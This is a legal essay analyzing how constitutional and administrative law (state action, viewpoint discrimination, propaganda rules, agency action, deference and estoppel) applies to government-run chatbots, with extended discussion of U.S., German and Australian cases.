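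The test is usually easy to meet for the benefits chatbot. Nickodem (2024), in *When Can a Public Official Face Liability for Blocking Users*, advises officials to assume that deleting or blocking on an account that clearly belongs to a government body will count as state action. A chatbot on the department's website is at least as official as the department's Facebook page.

*Lindke* would matter more for a chatbot that a politician runs. If a mayor's personal website had a chatbot that answered questions about her family, her campaign and the city's snow plowing, a resident whom it blocked would have to show that the mayor had authority to speak for the city about plowing and was using that authority on the site. A clear label saying that the site is personal would create a strong presumption in the mayor's favor. It would also help her, though less, if the chatbot only repeated announcements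 available on the city's website. But a label would not protect her if the chatbot were the only place to report an unplowed street.

The Court also distinguished deleting a comment from blocking a person. Whether a deletion is state action depends only on the post under which the comment appeared. A block applies to every post on the page, so one official post may be enough to make it state action. By the same reasoning, a filter that removes one insult about the mayor's dog might be a private matter, but banning the resident for that insult could be state action because it would also cut them off from answers about the city.

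The hardest case is a filter that the reseller switched on by default without anyone at the department knowing. *Lindke* repeats the rule from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that the state must be "responsible for the specific conduct of which the plaintiff complains". In *Blum*, private nursing homes decided to transfer patients, and the Court found no state action although the state paid most of the bills. The department would cite *Blum*, while the resident would cite *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Court held that a private doctor whom a state had hired to treat prisoners acted for the state. *West* seems closer, because the reseller is running the department's official channel rather than its own business. If the resident complains and the department leaves the filter on, the department's responsibility for it becomes hard to contest.

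### When the chatbot writes for the resident

A resident who tells the chatbot "Write to my legislator opposing it" is asking for help with their own speech. The government often pays for other people's speech, and the cases on when it may attach viewpoint conditions to the money are not consistent. Edwards (2025), in *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment*, finds that the government may define the limits of a program it funds, and has more freedom when it awards grants on merit, but may not impose a viewpoint on private expression.

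*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the government's best case. Federal regulations barred family planning clinics from using program money to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Court upheld the regulations 5–4, reasoning that the government may fund one activity without funding its alternative. As Schiller recounts, Chief Justice Rehnquist observed that when Congress set up a National Endowment for Democracy, it did not also have to fund a program promoting communism and fascism. Doctors could still say what they liked outside the program, and within it they could tell a patient that abortion was beyond its scope.

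In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it awarded grants. The Court reasoned that awarding competitive arts grants involves judging quality, and that the agency only had to take these standards into account. It warned that the case would be different if the agency used grants to penalize disfavored views.

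In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (1995), the university had a fund that paid outside printers for student publications, but it refused to pay a $5,862 bill for printing a Christian magazine. The Court held that because the university had set up the fund to encourage a diversity of private views, it could not exclude one of them.

*Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) involved a subject close to that of the benefits chatbot. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people, including people claiming welfare benefits, but barred those lawyers from arguing that existing welfare law was invalid. The Court struck down the restriction 5–4. The majority reasoned that a lawyer speaks for her client, not the government, and that the restriction distorted the way lawyers ordinarily work. It also explained *Rust*, in hindsight, as a case about government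 speech.

Now suppose the chatbot writes a letter in favor of the work requirement for anyone who asks, and refuses to write one against it.

The department's best argument is that the favorable letter is its own message. An agency could print postcards reading "I support the work requirement" and leave them on the counter for people to sign. It would not have to print the opposite card, and on this view the chatbot does the same thing more flexibly. *Rust* lets the government pay for one side, and in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) the Court held that Congress need not subsidize lobbying. The resident has lost nothing she had before, since she can still write the letter herself or ask any of several free chatbots.

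Her best argument rests on *Velazquez*. The letter will carry her name and her opinion, and her legislator will read it as hers. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its users as well as its creators, which seems plainly right for a letter written at her request. In *Rust* the message went from a government program to a patient, whereas this letter goes from a citizen to her government, which is using its control of the drafting tool to stop criticism of its own policy. She could use another chatbot, but the option of going elsewhere did not save the restriction in *Velazquez*, where the Court doubted that poor clients could find another lawyer. The analogy is weaker here, since another chatbot is much easier to find than a lawyer.

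I think a court would look at what else the chatbot writes. (Lawyers on both sides should gather that evidence first.) — 

the department's logs would show it. If the chatbot drafts complaints, job applications and letters on every other subject, the department has opened a general writing service and excluded one opinion from it, and *Velazquez* and *Rosenberger* should control. If all it offers is a single letter that officials wrote in advance, the postcard comparison is fair and the department should win.

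*Finley* does not help the department much on this point. The chatbot can write another letter for almost nothing, so the department does not need to choose the best applicants, as the agency in *Finley* did. The case does offer some support for an instruction to keep every letter civil, provided that the chatbot applies it to both sides.

The department can avoid most of this by having the chatbot decline to write letters to legislators, whichever side they take. That limits the subject matter, which is reasonable for a service that exists to explain benefits. The chatbot can say that the task is outside its scope, as the doctors in *Rust* could.

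Bias is harder to detect in a weak letter than in a refusal. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), an advocacy paper, imagines an AI shaped by the state that declines to help draft a petition or, worse, "subtly redirects your argument". A resident who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets three weak paragraphs against the work requirement may send them without knowing that supporters get a page of statistics. To prove the bias, someone would have to request many letters on each side and compare them. Even then, the difference might come from the developer's training. *Rosenberger* and *Velazquez* both concerned a choice that the government had made, and it is an open question whether an agency makes such a choice by keeping a model after learning of its slant.

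Public universities are more exposed, because many now give students a chatbot for general use. CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* offers OpenAI's service for writing, editing and brainstorming, among other tasks. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions* lists 500,000 licenses for employees and students across the California State University system. Martha Lincoln, a professor in that system, complained in Tech Policy Press' *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight Over AI* that the $16.9 million product was a version of a free chatbot without special customization. The lack of customization helps to show that the university is not using the tool to deliver a message of its own.

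A student's opinion article written with such a tool is the student's speech, much as the Christian magazine was in *Rosenberger*. If the university instructed the chatbot to help with articles for a tuition increase but not against one, it would probably lose a viewpoint discrimination challenge. A chatbot that a department builds for a particular course is different because the department is using it to teach. Chico State notes that institutions can make custom versions for courses, and an instructor could set one up to argue only the prosecution's side of a mock trial.

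### Limits on the department's own message

When the department does speak for itself, the Free Speech Clause leaves it free to take a side, but other laws do not always.

The Establishment Clause of the First Amendment bars the government from officially preferring a religion. Under *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), courts interpret the clause by looking to historical practice, and the rule against preferring one denomination, from *Larson v. Valente* (1982), still applies. Suppose a resident asks the department's chatbot where she can get food tonight, and it lists the church pantries but leaves out the one at the mosque. The department has broken that rule if the chatbot was instructed to leave it out, but probably not if nobody has updated the list.

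Intent also matters under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) requires proof that officials acted because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An instruction to ask residents with Hispanic names for extra proof of citizenship would be unconstitutional. But a model may have learned to give those residents more curt answers without any instruction. Under *Feeney*, a challenger would struggle to win even if the department knew about this, because knowing about an effect does not prove that officials wanted it. Civil rights statutes may prohibit some conduct that the clause does not.

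A government may try to persuade people but not threaten them into silencing others. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

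Suppose a grocery chain asks the benefits chatbot about renewing a contract with the department. The chatbot, as instructed, answers that renewal will go more smoothly if the stores stop letting an advocacy group collect signatures at their doors against the work requirement. This is the kind of indirect coercion alleged in *Vullo*. If the model invented the warning, the chain might still obey it, and the advocacy group would suffer the same harm. But no official would have meant to suppress anything, so the group's claim would be much weaker, at least until the department learned of the answer and failed to correct it.

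Appropriations acts also bar federal agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized, but they do not define the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets it to cover self-aggrandizement, purely partisan material and covert propaganda, which conceals that the agency is its source. The partisan category is narrow because GAO generally accepts messages with some connection to the agency's official work.

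GAO's 2015 decision on the Environmental Protection Agency is the most useful one for analyzing chatbots. The agency wrote a message supporting its clean water rule and used a service called Thunderclap to post it from supporters' social media accounts all at once. The supporters knew the agency had written it, but their followers could not tell, so GAO found that the message was covert propaganda. GAO also found that the agency had broken a separate ban on grassroots lobbying by linking to advocacy groups' pages that urged readers to contact Congress.

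This creates a problem for a federal agency that uses the postcard argument, because the better the argument works under the Free Speech Clause, the more the chatbot's letters look like covert propaganda. Suppose the Department of Agriculture's chatbot wrote letters to Congress in favor of work requirements but refused to write opposing ones. The agency would defend the refusal by saying that the letters were its own message, but members of Congress would see only constituents' names, as Thunderclap's readers did. GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch, however, and the Justice Department disagreed with GAO in 2005 about prepackaged news videos, arguing that purely informational material was not propaganda even if viewers did not know its source.

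The Hatch Act restricts the people who run the chatbot, not the software. It bars most federal executive branch employees from using their official authority to affect an election and from engaging in partisan political activity on duty. Similar but looser rules cover many state and local employees whose work is federally funded, which would include staff who run food assistance. Defending the work requirement is not partisan activity under these rules. Adding "remind users that the governor's opponent would cut their benefits" to the system prompt in October of an election year very likely is, and any discipline would fall on the employee who typed it.

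During the federal shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Department of Education changed furloughed employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators. A federal judge ruled that this violated the employees' First Amendment rights because the department had presented a partisan message as theirs. A chatbot that doesn't answer in an employee's name would avoid that particular problem.

States have their own rules against campaigning with public money. The leading case is *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), in which a taxpayer sued the director of California's parks department for spending public funds to promote a park bond measure. The California Supreme Court held that an agency may not spend public money on one side of an election campaign without clear authority from the legislature. The agency may still present the facts fairly to voters, and courts distinguish information from campaigning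 by the material's style, tenor and timing. The court added that officials who approve improper campaign spending without due care may have to repay it themselves.

If California voters were deciding whether to repeal a work requirement, a benefits chatbot there could explain what repeal would change and cost, but it could not tell them to vote no. Cases between explaining the measure and urging a vote are harder to judge, because a chatbot that has been giving arguments for the requirement all year will keep giving them during the campaign unless someone changes its instructions.

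### Party neutrality in Germany

German constitutional law goes further and requires ministers to stay neutral between political parties when they use their office, even outside election campaigns. The Federal Constitutional Court derives this duty from the parties' right to equal opportunity in political competition.

In November 2015 the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) called a demonstration against Chancellor Angela Merkel under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". Johanna Wanka, the education minister, responded with a press release on her ministry's website saying that the AfD deserved the red card instead. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that she had violated the party's rights. It held that a government may explain its policies and correct false claims about them, but may not use a ministry's resources to answer a political attack with one of its own.

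In 2022, the court ruled on Angela Merkel herself. Two years earlier, a politician from another party had become premier of the state of Thuringia with the AfD's votes. At a press conference during an official visit to South Africa, Merkel called this "unforgivable" and said that the result had to be reversed. The government published her remarks on official websites. Merkel could have made the same remarks in her role as a party politician, but she had spoken as chancellor, so the court found, by five votes to three, that both the statement and its publication violated the AfD's rights.

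An American president or governor has no such constitutional duty. If America.gov told users that the opposition party was unfit to govern, objections would rest mainly on appropriations law and the Hatch Act. In Germany, the party could take the government to the constitutional court over a similar statement.

The German rule could also apply to the documents that a chatbot searches. In 2020 the same court held that the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, was free as a politician to give an interview attacking the AfD, but that his ministry should not have put it on its website. A German ministry that loaded such an interview into its chatbot's document store could break the same rule each time the chatbot quoted it.

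## Deciding whether an answer is agency action

Administrative law lets a court set aside an agency's actions, but not most of its mere statements. The federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA) distinguishes the two. Its chapter on judicial review, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers only federal bodies, and the states' versions differ in detail, so this section assumes for now that the department in the example is a federal agency.

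### From agency action to finality

A challenger must first point to an "agency action". The kinds listed in section 551(13) of title 5 are a rule, order, license, sanction or relief, the equivalent or denial of any of these, and a failure to act. An order is the agency's final disposition of almost any matter other than rulemaking, so a decision to grant or refuse benefits counts as one. The definition of "rule" in section 551(4), in the U.S. Code (2020), includes any agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that is designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy.

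The action must usually also be final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another federal agency that running an irrigation project would endanger two species of fish, and ranchers who depended on the water sued. The Supreme Court held that the advice, a formal "biological opinion", was final because it met two conditions. It completed the Service's decision-making, and it had legal consequences, since it changed the terms on which the other agency could lawfully run the project.

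The Court took a practical approach to this test in *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co.* (2016). Three companies wanted to mine peat on 530 acres in Minnesota. The Army Corps of Engineers formally determined that the land contained waters covered by the Clean Water Act, because its wetlands had a significant connection to a river about 120 miles away. The Corps argued that the companies could not sue yet because they could either apply for a permit first, or mine without one and defend themselves if the government took them to court.

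The Court disagreed. The determination ended the Corps' factfinding on the question. A finding that the land held no such waters would have bound the government for five years and protected the owners from its enforcement suits, so the opposite finding denied them that protection. The Corps could revise the determination based on new information, but the Court said that this is true of many agency decisions and does not stop them from being final.

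The justices disagreed about why the determination qualified. Justice Kagan treated the agreement that bound the government as central. Justice Ginsburg would have relied on the determination's definitiveness and its immediate practical effect. The Court had used that language before *Bennett* and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, has kept using it since. Someone challenging a chatbot's answer would much prefer Ginsburg's reading, because an answer can have a large practical effect without binding anyone.

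If the action is a rule, a court may also have to decide whether the agency should have used notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, inviting comments and responding to the important ones. Rules with the force of law generally need this. Guidance does not, because it technically binds nobody (Zinberg 2024, *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*). The act also exempts rules about public benefits, but the federal food assistance statute requires notice and comment for that program's regulations.

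| | Agency action? | Final? | Notice and comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the income limit | Doubtful | No, unless the chatbot can turn an applicant away | No |
| Denial letter that a model drafted | Yes, an order | Yes, after any appeal that the program requires | No, because it decides one case |
| System prompt that interprets the statute | Probably, as a rule | Usually not on its own | Usually not, though the agency may still have to publish it |

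### The answer about the income limit

In *Independent Equipment Dealers Association v. EPA* (2004), a trade group asked the Environmental Protection Agency to confirm the group's reading of an engine regulation, and the agency wrote back that it disagreed. John Roberts, then an appeals court judge, held that the group could not challenge the letter because it restated the agency's existing position and so "left the world just as it found it". A chatbot that correctly answers "What is the income limit?" likewise only repeats a figure that the department has already set.

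Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that the limit for a family is $2,100 a month, when it is $2,800. The answer states a new limit, but nobody at the department adopted it, and the family's entitlement has not changed. If the family applies, a caseworker must use the real limit. The answer resembles the Corps' "preliminary" determinations in *Hawkes*, which only advised landowners that protected waters might be present.

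The Court in *Hawkes* also considered whether the companies had another adequate way to get into court. It thought applying for a permit was too slow and expensive to qualify, and cited a study which found that the average applicant for that kind of permit spent 788 days and $271,596. Applying for food assistance is free, so a judge would probably tell the family to apply and appeal if the department refuses. This is sensible law, but it doesn't help a family that never applied because it believed the chatbot.

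The family's best precedent is probably *Frozen Food Express v. United States* (1956), which *Hawkes* discusses. A federal commission had listed the goods that truckers could carry without its permission. The list only explained how the commission read the statute, yet the Court let a trucking company challenge it at once because it warned carriers that they risked criminal penalties. A chatbot's warning that recipients will commit fraud unless they report birthday money is closer to that list than a misstated limit is. But the commission had deliberately decided what its list would say, which the department has not done if the model made up the warning.

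The analysis will change once chatbots process applications, as the next version of America.gov is meant to. If the software rejects an applicant's household as ineligible and closes her file, it has denied relief. If it drops the application without notifying her, that may be a failure to act, which the definition of agency action also covers, as the Supreme Court noted in *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012). A court would give more weight to what happened to the application than to whether the chatbot's reply was labeled "general information".

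Labels can still make a small difference. *Finality and the Virtues of Jurisdictional Declarations*, an essay on *Hawkes* in The Regulatory Review, reports the government's point that the agencies might write a new agreement under which their determinations no longer bound them. A department can similarly state in one sentence that only a caseworker's written decision counts. That makes the chatbot's answers harder to challenge, but also less useful to the people who need them.

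### What earlier tools told the public

The best evidence on how such answers go wrong predates chatbots that write their own sentences. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed the automated tools that federal agencies used to explain the law and compared two of them closely with the statutes, regulations and cases. In the fall of 2021, they also held ten interviews with officials from the immigration service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal student aid office and the General Services Administration.

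The immigration service's chatbot, Emma, sorted typed questions by topic and returned text that staff had approved. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months. Emma answered that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. A user had to follow a link that did not look important and keep reading to find that warning.

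The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asked users a fixed series of questions and then gave an "answer". It told a hypothetical car salesman that he could deduct the cost of a business degree, although the IRS has often fought such deductions in court, with mixed results. It also erred against taxpayers. It would tell a swimmer's parents that her athletic scholarship was taxable income, but under a 1977 IRS ruling, such a scholarship is not taxable if the university would keep paying even when the student could not compete.

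These departures from the law came from the officials' preference for short answers, not from programming errors. The officials said users do not read long answers, but a short answer to a complicated legal question has to leave something out. Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity", meaning a simple explanation of law that remains complex.

Officials were confident in their tools. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", since lawyers and specialists had approved all of it. At worst, the tool matched a question to the wrong approved answer. Some officials also said that users did not rely on the answers, which were only "information". None of the agencies gave the public an archive of old answers, so someone who had followed an answer could struggle to show later what it had been.

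The officials were right that these answers have no binding legal force, but it is less certain that they were right about how the public uses them. The IRS tool had more than five million visits in 2020, and in 2021 the agency's staff answered only 11% of calls, so many people presumably had no other source of help. But Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, and visit counts don't show how many people acted on what they read.

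Their work led to nonbinding recommendations in 2022 from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (Recommendation 2022-3) advises agencies to let users save a dated record of the conversation and to keep a searchable public archive of changes. An agency that believes it can depart from its tool's answers should say so prominently, including in the saved record. Blank and Osofsky had proposed that some general statements by these tools should bind the agency when people reasonably rely on them, but ACUS asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense to penalties.

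ACUS's advice to publish the programmed questions and answers doesn't fit a generative model, which composes each reply and has no such list. The nearest equivalents are the system prompt, the documents the model searches and a sample of test answers. The officials' claim that nothing inaccurate could appear is also harder to defend for a generative model, because nobody approves its sentences in advance. Blank and Osofsky's later book chapter, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), covers research that ended in 2023, so comparable work on current agency chatbots is still missing.

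ACUS had assumed that users could reach a person if the tool failed them. But *Automating Federal Agencies*, by Blank and Osofsky, describes a Trump administration proposal to replace many federal workers with chatbots and similar systems.

### A denial letter that a model drafted

Suppose a caseworker decides to refuse an application, and a model turns her notes into a letter sent in the department's name. The letter announces an order, which is final once the applicant has used any appeal the program requires. Using software to draft the letter doesn't change whether the refusal is an order or whether it is final, just as using a typist wouldn't.

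Having a model write the letter may affect whether it survives review. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If the caseworker refused the application because pay slips were missing, but the model wrote that the family earned too much, the department has to defend the reason in the letter. It will lose if the file shows a low income, even though the missing pay slips might have justified the refusal.

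A more polished letter can create a different problem, which is that its stated reasoning may have had nothing to do with the decision. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, observe that the APA forces policymakers to give cogent written accounts of their reasoning, which is often slow and difficult work. A model makes it easy to write such an account, even a false one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation seemed contrived. The justices could see the mismatch because they had an unusually full record, but an applicant with one letter and no logs would have much more trouble detecting one.

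If no official made the decision, the case law offers some support to both sides. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that the one who decides must hear the evidence. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that courts should not probe how an official reached a decision. An applicant therefore cannot ordinarily question a caseworker about how carefully she read the file. But if the logs show that software issued the refusal before anyone opened the file, there is no official's reasoning for the 1941 rule to protect. The food assistance statute also requires states to use civil service staff to certify households, which leaves little room for a fully automatic refusal.

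An applicant who wanted a refusal set aside would argue that no human had made the decision. In Australia, the government made that argument to avoid being bound by its own letter.

### An Australian letter that no official had read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, talked to both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated December 8, 2014, said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later claimed most of the interest.

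Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He testified that he had never decided to waive the interest and had believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court judges agreed that the letter naturally read as a full settlement, but two still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion, so the office had never used its power to waive the interest and remained free to refuse. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

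Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's description of a decision fitted most past cases but was quickly becoming out of date, since agencies were already using automated systems to decide matters in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether people outside the agency would take its conduct for a decision. Celantano had authority, it was his job to handle the request, and Pintarich had no warning that the letter was a mistake. Kerr argued that nobody could safely act on such a letter if an official could disown it by citing what he had privately meant. He also noted that the bank had lent money in reliance on Pintarich's letter.

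The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The appeal judges had not let Pintarich add contract and estoppel arguments, so the case does not settle whether those arguments would have helped him.

Kerr seems to have the better argument about letters that a model writes. The majority relied on the mistake being rare, but a department that sends thousands of unread letters a week cannot claim that its mistakes are rare. The majority's test is also awkward for agencies. If a letter is a decision only when an official has reached a conclusion, then an automatic refusal is not a decision, and the application is still pending.

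An American court would probably come closer to Kerr's result, at least on whether there was an act to review. The APA defines an order as an agency's disposition of a matter and doesn't mention a mental process. The department could still argue that it may correct a mistake. Estoppel and related rules would determine whether the applicant may keep what the letter promised her.

### Whether a system prompt is a rule

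Suppose an official adds this line to the benefits chatbot's system prompt: "Caring for a sick relative does not count as work under the statute." The statute does not say so, and the department has never published a regulation or memo on the point. No court appears to have decided whether such a line is a rule under section 551(4), but it fits the definition well. An official wrote it for the department's service, it governs every later conversation on the subject, and it tells the model how to read the law.

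If the line is a rule, the department may have to publish it. The Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. § 552) requires agencies to publish in the Federal Register the interpretations of general applicability that they adopt. They must also post online staff manuals and instructions to staff "that affect a member of the public". An agency generally cannot use unpublished material of either kind against someone who had no notice of it.

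Ramon Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, lived about 15 miles from the tribe's reservation in Arizona. He applied for federal assistance while the mine where he worked was on strike, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs refused him under a manual that limited the assistance to people living on reservations. The bureau had never published that limit in the Federal Register. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled for Ruiz and held that the bureau could not cut off otherwise eligible people under an unpublished rule. An applicant who lost benefits because a chatbot's hidden prompt excluded care work would have a similar complaint.

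The Congressional Review Act borrows this definition of a rule and requires agencies to report each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) sets out. The act exempts some internal rules, but the argument, taken literally, could require officials to report a new sentence in a chatbot's instructions. A judge might see that as a reason to doubt the argument.

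The department would probably argue that the prompt is an internal instruction. That argument works for much of a typical prompt, such as "Answer in plain English" and "link to the application form". These lines concern how the department runs its service, and it can change them without asking anyone. The argument does not work for the line about care work, because the same sentence in a staff handbook would be an instruction that affects the public. The department could reply that software is not "staff". That may be right on a literal reading, but agencies could then hide their interpretations by giving them to a machine instead of an employee.

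It also matters who wrote the prompt, because instructions from the developer or reseller are not obviously an agency statement, particularly if the department never saw them. It may also be hard to prove that the prompt produced a given answer. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that a Claude model with a system prompt telling it to be candid generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. The article leaves open whether the prompt or the model's underlying design was responsible.

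The lack of legal force is a better objection, but it excuses the department only from inviting comments on its prompt, not from publishing the interpretation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that interpretive rules lack the force of law and need no notice and comment, even when an agency reverses itself. They are still rules, however, and the publication duties expressly cover interpretations.

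An immediate lawsuit over the prompt is difficult because, under *Bennett*, the action needs legal consequences, and a line in a prompt usually has none until someone applies it to a case. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticizes this requirement because it overlaps with the test for whether a rule has legal force. He argues that, in effect, courts often cannot review guidance until the agency enforces it.

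The legal position changes if the same prompt controls decisions. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court said that guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats a headquarters document "as controlling in the field". Human staff can depart from guidance when a case calls for it, but a model that screens applications may be unable to, so an instruction that excludes every carer starts to look like a regulation issued without notice and comment. The objection would then fail even on that point. Models do sometimes fail to follow their instructions, but that would be a risky defense for an agency.

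Finally, the department might object that it constantly revises the prompt. Under *Hawkes*, the possibility of revision does not make a settled decision provisional, which partly answers the objection. A line that officials are still testing is different, because they have not finished deciding. But once the line is in use, frequent changes are a reason to keep a dated archive, as ACUS recommended for older tools, and hardly a reason for secrecy. SBA Office of Advocacy's *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* (2025) shows that publishing prompts is feasible. That office, which represents small businesses within the federal government, posted the system prompts it uses to analyze federal texts and invited other agencies to adapt them. Those prompts were not written for a public chatbot, and an agency might worry more that users would exploit a published chatbot prompt.

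The simplest solution is for the department to publish its reading of the statute in a memo, signed by someone with authority, and instruct the chatbot to follow it. The department can then leave its formatting instructions unpublished, though people can still ask for them through a records request. Anyone who wants the interpretation changed can petition for a rule.

### How much weight a court gives the chatbot's reading

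If a dispute about care work reached court, the department might hope that the judge would defer to its reading. Until 2024, courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits, for example by letting it define a term.

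Even under *Chevron*, a chatbot's answer would not have earned deference. In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Supreme Court considered customs letters that told importers how the government classified their goods. Forty-six offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 of these letters a year. The Court thought it self-refuting to suggest that rulings issued at that rate had the force of law, and a busy chatbot can produce that many answers in a day.

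*Loper Bright* left in place the approach of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which courts give an agency's view weight according to how persuasive it is. Judges look at how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. A chatbot's answer does badly on all three. It may give no reasons, or give reasons that the model generated for that answer, and the next user may get a different answer. A signed memo that works through the statute would do much better, and a chatbot answer that quotes the memo would add nothing to the memo's weight.

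Many chatbot answers explain regulations rather than statutes, and a separate doctrine applies to interpretations of regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation only if the reading is the agency's official position and reflects its considered judgment, so an improvised chatbot answer does not qualify. It is uncertain whether the doctrine will last after *Loper Bright*.

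The answers may be more useful to the department's opponents. If the logs show that the chatbot told thousands of people for a year that care work counts, the department will have trouble presenting the opposite view as its consistent position. It could reply that the chatbot's software is not the department and that no official ever held that view. That argument will be awkward for a department that told the public to ask the chatbot, but a judge may well accept it.

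## Working out what a person can recover after a wrong answer

Suppose the family that got the wrong income limit earns $2,400 a month. The chatbot tells them the limit is $2,100, so they don't apply. A year later, a neighbor tells them the limit is really $2,800. They apply, and the department approves them for $400 a month. They have missed twelve months of benefits, worth $4,800. They still have a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

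### Estoppel

The family's most natural argument is estoppel, a rule that holds a party to a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. It often works against a private company but has almost never worked against the federal government. We first assume that the department is a federal agency.

In 1945, two Idaho farmers told a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer that they were planting 460 acres of wheat, 400 of them reseeded on winter wheat land. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of it, the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court majority assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled for the government because regulations published in the Federal Register bind even people who have never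 read them. Justice Jackson, one of four dissenters, objected that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register would have no time to plant crops.

*Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) is closer to the family's case. A Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for benefits, so she did not file a written application and lost a year of payments. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay. The employee had not followed the agency's claims manual, but the manual had no legal force, and his error fell short of "affirmative misconduct".

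In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the wrong advice came from a private contractor. A nonprofit home health care provider asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare payments, whether it could bill Medicare for staff whose wages a federal job-training grant already covered. A Travelers manager wrongly said it could, and the government demanded $71,480 back. The Court found that the nonprofit would have lost even against a private party, because it only had to return money it should never have received and had relied on oral advice from a company it knew was a "mere conduit" without authority to settle policy questions.

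The family has a stronger claim of loss than the nonprofit because it missed benefits it could have had. Its case on reliance is mixed. The chatbot's answer is in writing, so someone can check the transcript later. But the Court valued written advice partly because writing makes the author reflect, and no official reflected on this answer beforehand.

In *Heckler*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government. Six years later, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), it ruled out estoppel for claims to federal money that no statute allows. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. Before taking overtime, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist gave him wrong advice and an outdated form, both based on a rule that Congress had replaced in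 1982. He earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute provides. The Court held that no official's advice could change that. Otherwise, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could defeat it by telling people it did not apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the clause was irrelevant, because Congress had already appropriated money for the program and the dispute was only about how to administer it.

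An old leaflet in the chatbot's document store could mislead the family just as the form misled Richmond. One of the Court's practical concerns was collusion and invented claims of bad advice, which complete chat logs would make easier to detect. Another was unpredictable costs, which are a bigger problem with a chatbot than with an employee because one bad document can mislead thousands of families in a week. But better logs would not exempt the family from the constitutional rule, so it would recover nothing on an estoppel claim against a federal agency.

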